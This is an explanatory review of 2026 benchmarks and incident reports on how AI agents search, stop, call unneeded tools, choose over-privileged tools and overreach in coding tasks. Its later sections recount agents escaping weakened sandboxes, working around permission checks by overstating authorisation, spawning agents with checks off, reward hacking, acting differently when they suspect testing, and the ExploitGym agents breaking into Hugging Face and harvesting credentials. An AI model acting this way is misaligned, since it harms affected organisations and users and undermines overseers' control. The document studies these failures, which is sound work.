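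| Adding documents that indicate there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The prompts worked better on unanswerable questions than most did with the broken search tool. Telling a model that it could abstain, without mentioning a price, cut the cost by about a quarter. But models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions under every remedy.

A careful reader can usually tell without searching that these questions have no answer. In practical tasks, an agent often has to do some searching before it can tell that it needs no more. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that pairs tasks an agent should carry out with tasks it should not, points out that the reason to hold back may become clear only after the agent has used its tools.

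### Searches that add nothing

Wasted searches are difficult to identify on harder research questions. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had already marked which documents were relevant to each question, so the researchers could tell when a search found a new one. Depending on the agent, 77% to 94% of searches found no new relevant documents.

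More searching was not associated with better results. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Incorrect attempts were about two to three times as long as correct ones, and most of the extra length came after the last useful discovery.

The extra searches may still have been worth making at the time. A search that deducts 0.01 points and has a 10% chance of finding a document worth 1 point is worth making, even though nine out of ten such searches find nothing. In between 48% and 64% of the incorrect attempts, the agent never found a document that contained the answer. Liu and colleagues describe the long tail of searches as "rational continuation under failed retrieval", since the agent still lacked an answer. The agents needed better queries,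 and stopping earlier would have saved money but would not have corrected their answers.

Searches are easier to call wasteful after an agent has found a document sufficient to derive the answer. From then on, 58% to 74% of searches added no new evidence. But the agent did not have the annotators' labels and may have been checking what it had found. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming the agent would have given the same answer when cut off.

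### Agents that stop too early

Shopping agents clearly show the opposite error. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built simulated online marketplaces in which exactly one product best met each request. The control version presented products neutrally. The other version promoted other products through sponsored listings, biased rankings, fees that appeared late and similar commercial techniques, but all the information an agent needed was still available and true.

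In the hardest tasks, the shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, on a high reasoning setting, bought the best product in 90% of control runs and in none of the 50 runs with the commercial techniques. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the basic requirements, although the best product was on a later page and there was no stated penalty for looking further.

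In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of prominence by moving one inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the page and changing nothing else. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48, so the promotion affected what they bought as well as what they found.

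Instructions to search widely and check before buying raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success on the hardest tasks only from 0% to 13.3%. An optional tool that prompted the agent to justify why its search was complete, based on what it had seen, raised success to 66.7%. Combining that tool with a fixed written record of the user's requirements raised it to 80%. The researchers measured running time with another model on the smaller shop. There, the agent took 2.6 times as long as the original with the combined system and 2.2 times as long with the instructions alone, so extra effort by itself explains little of the gain.

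*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports a similar difference between instructions and outside control. The research agent tended to write its report after finding the first explanation that looked defensible. Rewording the prompt changed where the agent started searching, but it still approved its own answer. An external program that blocked the agent from finishing made it search further, although one of those longer searches ended with the same answer as before.

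Agents also stop searching too early when no website profits from it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents, one of which was better. Across 30 runs, the delegating agent usually committed to one within a few rounds and stayed with it, sometimes choosing the worse one for almost the whole run. A standard algorithm that keeps testing both options settled on the better one much more reliably. In a more extreme case, from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), qwen3.7-max ended a research task after four turns and about 65 seconds, having written a hypothesis but run no experiments.

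*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, cites SeekBench, an earlier study in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts. It also cites findings that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

### What decides the direction of the error

When an agent stops searching seems to depend largely on whether it has already seen something that looks like an acceptable answer. It keeps going when a broken search tool returns nothing acceptable, and stops when the first page of a shop is full of products that meet the basic requirements. The same explanation fits the long failed searches that Liu and colleagues observed, and the finding that the open models were, if anything, more likely to answer after an earlier useful result. An agent with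 this habit searches too long when it finds nothing and too little when it finds something adequate early. This remains a hypothesis because no experiment here varied this factor alone across both situations. Qwen2.5-7B is also an exception, since it often gave up on the broken tool after one bad result.

The type of error that causes the most failures also depends on the task. According to *Explore Before Committing* (2026), early mistakes in exploration are the main cause of failure on BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts online. On two other benchmarks, FRAMES and GAIA, failures come more from later steps such as using tools or combining the evidence.

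Different models can err in opposite directions on the same task with the same tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real conversations. Each model answered once without web search, once with compulsory search, and once with a free choice. The researchers scored the answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 1, and worked out the best possible choice by comparing the results with and without search for each item. Four of the models show the range (the share of items on which the model searched is in brackets):

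| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Llama searched every time and Mistral never did, although searching on a little over half of the items would have been best for both. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have but often on the wrong items, so counting its searches would not have revealed the problem. The last column uses whichever of two answers scored better, so it includes some luck and overstates what a model could achieve.

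Search can also do harm. When GPT-OSS-120B already gave a highly accurate answer without searching, forcing it to search made the answer worse in 32% of cases. Good's theorem does not apply to these models because they could not always ignore misleading results, so a search can have negative value even when it is free.

The effect of training is harder to isolate. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) attributes premature decisions to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions. It argues that these agents rarely explore, so later reinforcement learning has little exploration to reward. Xie and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the final result encourages the opposite problem, long and inefficient reasoning. Search-R1, which was trained with that kind of reward, made both errors with the broken tool, answering from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions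 and using up its budget on 45%. Experiments that directly reward stopping provide better evidence about training than comparisons between finished models.

More reasoning also affects different agents differently. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when its tool was permanently broken, up from 11% with the mode off. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result. On one of CAVEAT's smaller shops, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning from low to high increased its success rate from 51.7% to 90%. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled its tokens per correct response and barely changed its overall accuracy, though the token count includes reasoning as well as searching.

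Larger models are better at deciding when to stop in some tests. In CAVEAT's smaller shop at low reasoning effort, the three sizes of GPT-5.6 bought the best product in 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of runs, from smallest to largest. All three sizes of the older GPT-5 scored 0%. With the broken search tool, however, Qwen3-32B was only slightly more likely to stop than models a quarter of its size. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer.

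*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) also tests whether agents know when to stop instead of act. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* points out that this paper gives agents a fixed search budget, which can act as a deadline. When told its budget, Qwen3-32B answered around the sixth action and, unlike the smaller models, seemed to respond to accumulating failures, but the comparison at the same step showed no such response. A larger model may therefore stop earlier because it manages a deadline better, not because it is better at judging whether another search is worthwhile.

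### Waste and motive

Telling an agent how many points each tool call deducts makes it possible to judge whether its calls are wasteful by the objective it was given. The small models' calls to the broken tool were wasteful by this standard, because the models kept making them even though they judged the results useless and lost points. Where calls deducted no points, the same behaviour used up the user's time and money but did not clearly conflict with the agent's instructions.

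Neither case is good evidence that the agent seeks information because it is useful. An agent that gathered knowledge as an instrumental goal would have reason to abandon a source it considered useless, particularly when a better one was available. In a further experiment, agents also had a slower backup search that always worked, and the prompt suggested using it when the main search was not helping. With the main tool permanently broken, Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions, compared with 95% for Qwen3-32B. Llama's persistence looks more like a habit of repeating the last kind of action than a plan to learn more.

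Agents that are free to explore do not always do so. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in simulated environments without a task and asked them to gather as much useful information as they could in 100 steps. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, found only 22% and 29% of the things the researchers marked for discovery. They often repeated the same actions or stopped early. This could reflect a lack of skill, since the prompt told them to explore.

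*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions in agents' environments and measured how often the agents found them and how often they used them. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, every model found the solution in more than 90% of runs but used it in at most 6.3%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, they found it in about 80% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. The paper attributes the gap to a lack of curiosity, but these rates are also consistent with some agents treating a ready-made solution as cheating or as irrelevant to the task.

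In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated agents' beliefs in simple grid worlds from the agents' reports and the model's internal activity. The agents often had the relevant information but did not act on it consistently. The researchers caution that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

In these search experiments, the agent was allowed to use every source, so stopping early does not show that it would avoid information it was not allowed to use. A shopping agent that stopped on page 1 of 88 might still have clicked a link to another customer's order history if that page had included one.

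## Experiments on unneeded access to data and tools

Five benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents go beyond what a task requires, whether by calling extra tools, reading sensitive data or changing files.

### Fetching more personal data than a request needs

*OverAct*, the benchmark behind the bank-balance example, contains 720 requests to assistants in eight fields, including banking, healthcare, email and smart homes, with six tools in each field. For each of 240 original requests, two annotators picked the smallest set of tools that would satisfy it, counting only what the user's words directly called for. Zhang and colleagues then paraphrased each request into precise, moderately specific and vague versions, and kept the same set of tools as the reference for all three.

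Seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families handled every request three times. On average, the models called 1.18 to 2.39 times as many tools as the reference set contained. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones. If a request needs only one of six available tools, a ratio of 2.7 means that the model calls about a third of the five it doesn't need.

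DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, 1.18, partly because it failed to call 20% of the tools it needed. A model that calls one wrong tool instead of the right one still gets a ratio of 1. Subtracting the share of needed tools that a model called from its ratio gives the number of unneeded calls per needed tool, which is a fairer measure. This was 0.38 for DeepSeek-v3 and 1.43 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the model with the highest ratio.

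Most of the extra calls were closely related to the user's request. Different models tended to pick the same extra tools, and they were more likely to call a tool if its description resembled the user's wording. This looks more like excessive helpfulness than a general drive to gather knowledge. An agent that collected information because it might serve other goals would have reason to fetch account details or door-lock records whatever the user asked.

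### A threshold for calling a tool

Zhang and colleagues explain the extra calls by comparing two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the request needs a certain tool, m the cost of omitting a needed tool, and u the cost of calling an unneeded one. The expected costs are

calling: (1 − p) · u

not calling: p · m

The agent should call the tool when p · m is greater than (1 − p) · u, which rearranges to

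p > u / (u + m) = 1 / (1 + r), where r = m / u

If the two errors are equally bad, r is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If omitting a needed call is nine times as bad as making an unneeded one, the threshold is 0.1, so the agent should call a tool even if it is 85% sure that the request does not need it. Training that penalised incomplete answers but not unneeded calls would push the threshold towards zero.

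This account predicts that vague requests will lead to more extra calls, because they make more tools look possibly relevant, and that each added tool will increase the excess by less, because it is less relevant than the last. Both predictions held. The ratio rose to 1.97 as the number of available tools grew from 4 to 24, but only to 2.00 with 36 tools. Changing how randomly the models generated text made no significant difference, which fits a stable threshold.

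However, Zhang and colleagues did not measure p or r inside any model, and they calibrated the account after seeing the results. A model that only matched words in the request to words in the tool descriptions would behave much the same way.

In the same formula, a penalty of c on every call raises the threshold to (u + c) / (u + m). With u = 1 and m = 9, a penalty of 1 doubles the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2. If both errors are ten times as serious (u = 10 and m = 90), the same penalty raises it only from 0.10 to 0.11. A flat penalty also doesn't depend on what data a call exposes. One banking tool returns a balance, while another returns the customer's address, phone number and part of their social security number. To protect the more sensitive data, the designer would have to raise u for the tools that reveal it.

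### Instructions, permission lists and self-checks

Zhang and colleagues tried five changes to the prompt. The last column below subtracts the second from the first, as before.

| Instruction to the model | Tools called per needed tool | Share of needed tools called | Unneeded calls per needed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.72 | 93% | 0.79 |
| State what the user wants before acting | 1.74 | 96% | 0.78 |
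| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% | 0.53 |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% | 0.35 |
| Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% | 0.32 |
| Use only the tools on an exact list | 0.96 | 95% | 0.01 |

The benchmark has no user to answer questions, so a model that asked a question got the same score as one that called no tools. Asking would probably work better in a real conversation.

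An exact permission list almost eliminated unneeded calls, but whoever writes it has to know in advance which tools the request needs. Adding spare tools to the list increased the models' unneeded calls roughly in proportion. A bank that gave its assistant one broad list for all customers would therefore get little protection from it.

The researchers also tested a "self-audit" procedure that needs no list. The model writes down the tools it plans to call, identifies the words in the request that justify each one, and removes any tool it cannot justify. On moderately specific and vague requests, the self-audit cut privacy-weighted excess by 43% across four models. This measure counts the categories of personal data that the unneeded calls expose. Writing justifications without removing any tools increased the excess by 9%, while removing tools without writing justifications cut it by more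 than a third.

The self-audit also removed some needed calls, and the share of needed tools that the models called fell from 94% to 89%. It removed about eleven unneeded calls for every needed one. In the threshold model, the self-audit is worthwhile if r is below about eleven.

The self-audit can fail when a request is vague. One user asked for "the latest" on their social media, and the model justified four of the five tools it had planned to call, including private messages. The self-audit also increased privacy-weighted excess by 26% for DeepSeek-v3, which made few calls to begin with.

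### Choosing a broader tool than the task needs

An agent can also access more data than it needs by choosing a broad tool when a narrow one would be enough. For example, it could look up an appointment with a tool that reads only the calendar or with one that opens a whole workspace, including email and files.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated tasks to test whether agents use broader tools than they need. Each task had three narrow tools and three broad ones with higher privileges, meaning wider access or more authority, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to a narrow tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a retry would have worked. The broad tools worked immediately. The researchers counted a violation if the agent used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow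 one.

Violation rates ranged from about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65% for Qwen3-8B, and six of the eleven models exceeded 30%. In the 99 tasks where the broad tools exposed more data than necessary, the rates ranged from 1% to 55%. Nine of the models chose broad tools less often in those tasks than in tasks where the tools gave them administrator-level authority.

Failures made violations more common. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool too soon in 53 tasks. It had tried no narrow tool in 5 of them, one in 13, and two in 35. A person might reasonably try a more powerful method after two others had failed, so this strict count overstates how careless GPT-5.2 was.

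A fixed penalty per call would have made the problem worse. The task took one call with a broad tool and at least two with narrow ones, so an agent trying to make fewer calls would choose a broad tool.

General safety training did not reliably reduce violations. Yang and colleagues tested two models trained with AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4 to 10.5, but its violation rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its violation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A prompt telling models to prefer narrow tools and to retry them helped, but it helped less after failures.

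The researchers then trained three small Qwen models specifically to prefer narrow tools. The models first imitated 1,994 example conversations, then went through reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- 1 for completing the task with narrow tools alone
- 0.3 for using a broad tool after trying every narrow one
- −1 for using a broad tool sooner
- 0.1 for other attempts, such as unfinished ones that avoided broad tools

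A small adjustment discouraged long or inefficient attempts. The violation rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, ended with a rate of 18.9%. All three models kept at least about 96% of their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

Here the penalty depends on the kind of access, not the number of calls, and the penalty for using a broad tool early is larger than any reward for success. It is less clear whether the models learned to weigh privileges. The training and test tasks were different, but in both sets the narrow tools failed once and then worked, so a model could do well just by learning to retry after an error.

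### When the broad option is more convenient

Some agents work from "skills", written documents that describe a kind of task, its limits and the usual steps. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on choosing a skill and then choosing tools under it. The tasks involved email, online shopping and computer files.

In the first stage, the model picked from 20 skills for each of 600 requests. For example, one email skill could only count messages, list folders and search basic details, while another could manage the whole mailbox. Either could report how many messages were unread. In the second stage, the model received a suitable skill and its full document for each of 1,543 requests, then picked from all the tools in that field. The model failed a request if its choice was broader than the reference answer or if it gave no usable answer.

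| Stage and type of request | Failure rate across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Choosing a skill, all requests | 35.5% to 52.7% |
| Clear requests | 3.3% to 16.7% |
| Wording that implied a wider scope than necessary | 75.3% to 87.3% |
| Choosing tools, all requests | 45.2% to 66.6% |
| Clear requests | 4.5% to 50.9% |
| Broad tools that were easier to use | 75.0% to 97.8% |
| Requests close to the skill's limits | 71.1% to 96.0% |

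The broad tools were often easier to use because they needed less input. To count messages with the narrowest tool, the model had to name an account and a folder, whereas a tool that summarised the whole inbox needed neither.

The overall rates are hard to interpret. In the first stage, models were instructed to choose a skill that could accomplish the task, with no mention of choosing the narrowest, so a model that picked the mailbox manager had followed its instructions. In the second stage, the scoring counted any tool outside the reference set as excess privilege, even a harmless one.

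Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice and that other software should enforce them. But under that scoring rule, the failure rate does not measure how often a model broke a limit stated in the document. In online shopping, each of the ten models matched the reference tools exactly on at most 2.2% of requests, so the reference answers there may depend on distinctions that are unclear in the documents. However, two of the researchers checked 200 reference answers across the benchmark and agreed on 96.5% of them. The difference between clear and convenient requests is better evidence than either overall rate because the same scoring rule applied to both.

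### Reading secrets and deleting files

Coding agents run commands and edit files on a user's computer, so they can change or delete data as well as read it. Penalizing an agent for gathering information might discourage unneeded reading, but it would not directly discourage deletion.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four products (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) on 500 harmless tasks, with about 7,500 attempts in total. They counted an action as overeager if the user had not authorised it and it either changed something or read a place they had marked as sensitive, such as stored access keys. They did not count unneeded reading of ordinary files. They turned off the products' confirmation requests and judged the results by fixed rules rather than with another model.

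In one task, a user asked Claude Code to tidy a folder, and it deleted the only copy of the credentials for a live system. In another, a user asked it to deploy a program to a test environment. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, searched the command history for a database password, copied it into a settings file and completed the deployment. The password was directly useful for the task, so a small penalty for reading the history would probably not have stopped the agent.

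Qu and colleagues broke the results down by type in a repeat of the benchmark with a different random seed:

| Type of overreach | Tasks | Claude Code | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting credentials | 30 | 26.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Exposing personal data | 10 | 60.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Removing too much in a clean-up | 25 | 8.0% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 36.0% |
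| Destroying data | 25 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 12.8% |

Claude Code collected credentials more often than it removed too much in a clean-up, while Gemini CLI did the opposite. A single overall rate does not show this difference. The table is a poor guide to which product is safest because the products ran different sets of models and only ten tasks involved personal data.

### Does stating the limits help?

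Qu and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt no longer says what the user has authorised. In 76 hand-picked tasks, they removed this statement and left everything else the same. In the full set of 500, the statement varied along with four other features, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files. These are the overeager rates for Claude Code:

| Model | 76 tasks, limits stated | Same tasks, limits removed | Full set, limits stated | Full set, no limits stated |
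|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0% | 17.1% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | – | – |

The paired tasks isolate the effect of the statement, and the increase was statistically significant for all three models. In the full set, the differences were only 2.6 and 3.1 percentage points, and neither was significant. Results on the small set also varied with the random seed. With another seed, the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Stating the limits can prevent overreach in some tasks, but its average effect across many kinds of task may be small.

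Real users seldom list what an agent must leave alone. A benchmark that states these limits in every prompt tests whether the agent obeys them when told, which may not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

### What the 19.5% figure measures

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up benchmark, tested the same four products with five models each and reported overeager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 attempts at harmless tasks. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The product accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest.

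The researchers designed the tests to provoke overreach, and they state that the result is not a natural base rate. They used Thompson sampling to direct some attempts towards types of task that had already caused trouble. They also added pressure to the tasks, such as a claim that a demonstration was five minutes away, a file containing an access key, or the sentence "Feel free to clean up anything else". That sentence arguably gave the agent permission to tidy up.

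The definition of overreach was also very broad. It included specific forbidden actions and any file the agent added or deleted, even one the user would have accepted. One task counted as complete when the agent produced a database migration script, which is an added file. Forbidden actions alone averaged between 1.6% and 6.5% over successive stretches of the test, so most of the 19.5% seems to come from the rule about files.

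The broader definition may also help explain why the two benchmarks rank the products differently. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the earlier benchmark recorded overreach in 27.7% of attempts for Claude Code and 1.1% for OpenHands. In SNARE, the figures were 19.6% and 42.8%. Differences in the tasks and the added pressure may also have contributed.

### Whether users want the extra help

All these benchmarks depend on somebody's judgment of what a task needs, and users may welcome more than the minimum. In OverAct, for example, one user asks for "an update on my finances". The reference set contains only the current account balance, although most people would probably also want to know about their savings. Because the vague requests share a reference set with the precise ones, some of the increase in "unneeded" calls comes from the benchmark's design.

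To test this objection, Zhang and colleagues took 100 requests for which a model had made at least one extra call. They asked people to imagine making each request and say whether they would have wanted each extra call.

| Type of request | Wanted | Neutral | Unwanted | Extra calls rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0% | 7% | 93% | 30 |
| Moderately specific | 8% | 13% | 79% | 105 |
| Vague | 16% | 20% | 64% | 205 |
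| All | 12% | 17% | 71% | 340 |

The objection therefore applies to some of the calls, but most were unwanted even when the request was vague. If these calls are typical, counting only unwanted ones would reduce the average excess from about 0.7 calls per request to about 0.5.

Whether the extra calls were worth making still depends on r, which is how many times worse it is to miss a wanted call than to make an unwanted one. If neutral calls make no difference, the extra calls for vague requests were worthwhile as a group only if r is above about four, because there were about four unwanted calls for every wanted one. For moderately specific requests, r would have to be above ten. For precise requests, no value of r would justify the extra calls, because the raters wanted none of them. At the example value of r = 9, an assistant should make the extra calls only when the request is vague.

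The ratings are also limited because the raters only imagined making a request, and they judged whether they wanted each action, not how much harm it might do. An unwanted look at someone's medical diagnoses may be much worse than an unwanted look at their heating schedule. If so, r should be lower for the diagnoses.

People also disagreed with some of the labels that the rules gave to coding agents' attempts. Two reviewers examined 50 attempts from the first benchmark. The rules had marked 25 of them as overeager. One reviewer agreed with 19 of those 25 labels and the other with 15. Neither found any overeager attempts that the rules had missed, so the rules appear to err on the side of strictness.

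The objection is weaker in Yang and colleagues' tests, where the narrow tool would have given the user the same result. At most, the broad tool might save a little time.

A user's approval does not always mean that an agent may access the data. For example, a hospital's rules may forbid an assistant from opening a patient's full record for a receptionist, even if the receptionist would find it helpful.

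## Records from deployed and internally tested systems

AI developers also publish records of what their models do in internal tests and in ordinary use, often in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Some of these records describe agents that broke into the computers of real organisations.

### Reaching outside a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can read or change. Anthropic ran several models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened so that they could reach credentials or files outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used such credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5.

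These rates measure unauthorised gathering when leaving the sandbox is easy. A low rate could mean that a model respected the boundary or that it saw nothing useful beyond it. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to rank the two models, since distinguishing it from chance would take about 60,000 scenarios per model. A few dozen scenarios would be enough to confirm the gap between either of them and Mythos 5.

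Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also looked for such suspicion in its automated behavioural audit, using tools that examine a model's internal activity. It found evidence connecting a belief that the model was being tested to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for barely estimating how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

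As a rough illustration, suppose that suspicion stopped Mythos 5.2 from reaching outside the sandbox in 43% of scenarios, a figure taken from a different test, and had no effect in the others. Its rate without suspicion would then be 3.1% / 0.57, or about 5.4%. For that rate to be as high as 39%, suspicion would have to suppress the behaviour in 92% of scenarios. Suspicion could also make the behaviour more common, if a model takes less care in an environment that it believes is fake.

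### Ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 includes results from monitoring the model's use inside the company. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken software that was supposed to check its permissions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found these behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

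That rate is low partly because it is measured per completion, not per task. If a completion is a single response and an agent needs 100 responses to finish a task, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 1% of tasks. The model also had no broken permission check to work around in most completions, whereas it had a way to escape in every scenario in the weakened sandbox.

A small obstacle can lead an agent to search far beyond its task. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on the same machine. The post had to show a particular update time, which the site's interface had no way to set. The agent explored its environment broadly, gave itself full administrator rights and changed the time. Training then rewarded it for succeeding.

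The agent could not have completed the task through the interface, so its exploration was useful. This shows a weakness in judging authorisation by what a task requires. A faulty task can require access nobody meant to give, and an agent that treats the requirement as permission will take that access.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got around the restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks.

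Two models took part. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. Both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, including filters for dangerous cybersecurity work and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI leaves such filters out of these tests to measure a model's full capabilities. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

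The agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private files belonging to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, and read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. They also broke into four accounts on four publicly available services, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

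According to Hugging Face, most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, said the agent was mapping out what it could do, not trying to break things. Whenever it made a destructive request to a cloud service, it used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out.

### What the answers were worth

If an agent scores 1 point for solving a task and has probability p of solving it honestly, a reliable copy of the solution raises its expected score by 1 − p, which is almost a full point when p is close to 0.

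In OpenAI's internal tests, agents exchanged requests and findings on an improvised message board. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that came up on the board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up there as any other task. The formula predicts this for an agent that cares about its score and gives no weight to permission. However, OpenAI also found that agents used the board more when they reasoned for longer. Agents may spend longer on tasks they cannot solve, so the figures do not show whether they used the board because the answer was worth more to them or because they had more time to look for it.

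The intrusion was plainly unauthorised, but the failed actions do not make it wasteful by the agents' own measure. If the campaign had served a single task, it would have been worthwhile as long as each action deducted less than about 0.00006 points from the score. The agents shared what they found, so the possible gain was much larger. If the campaign had made all 198 unsolved tasks solvable, the break-even deduction would have been about 0.011 points per action.

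Much of what the agents took was access rather than answers. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in later test runs could use them. This fits the theory that access is useful as a means to an end. But every agent here was pursuing much the same end, a better score on a security benchmark, so the incident is weak evidence about what agents with other goals would collect.

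### What OpenAI concluded about causes

OpenAI classifies the behaviour as reward hacking. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of three factors: tasks that may have been impossible, models that hardly ever gave up, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work.

Each of these had precedents in training. On May 8, an agent that could not open the online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to break through the restriction on internet access. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it, and agents that found such notes began to write their own. In another training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It found a way to read the original, copied it, and received a reward.

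OpenAI searched the records of past training and found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the runs that led to the research model. Probing of forbidden infrastructure also increased over the part of one run that the company examined. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice environments had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments that the model had not trained on. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training runs.

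Training may have turned collecting credentials from a means to an end into a habit, as with the agent that learned to collect spare keys. But the credentials in the Hugging Face incident were useful, so an agent that had calculated their value could have behaved the same way as one that collected them only out of habit.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the missing safeguards (the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product) cut the tendency to compromise forbidden systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. The effect was much larger than the one Qu and colleagues found across their full set of coding tasks from stating the user's limits. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed.

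### Why the rates are so far apart

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which the model had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident in those missed transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

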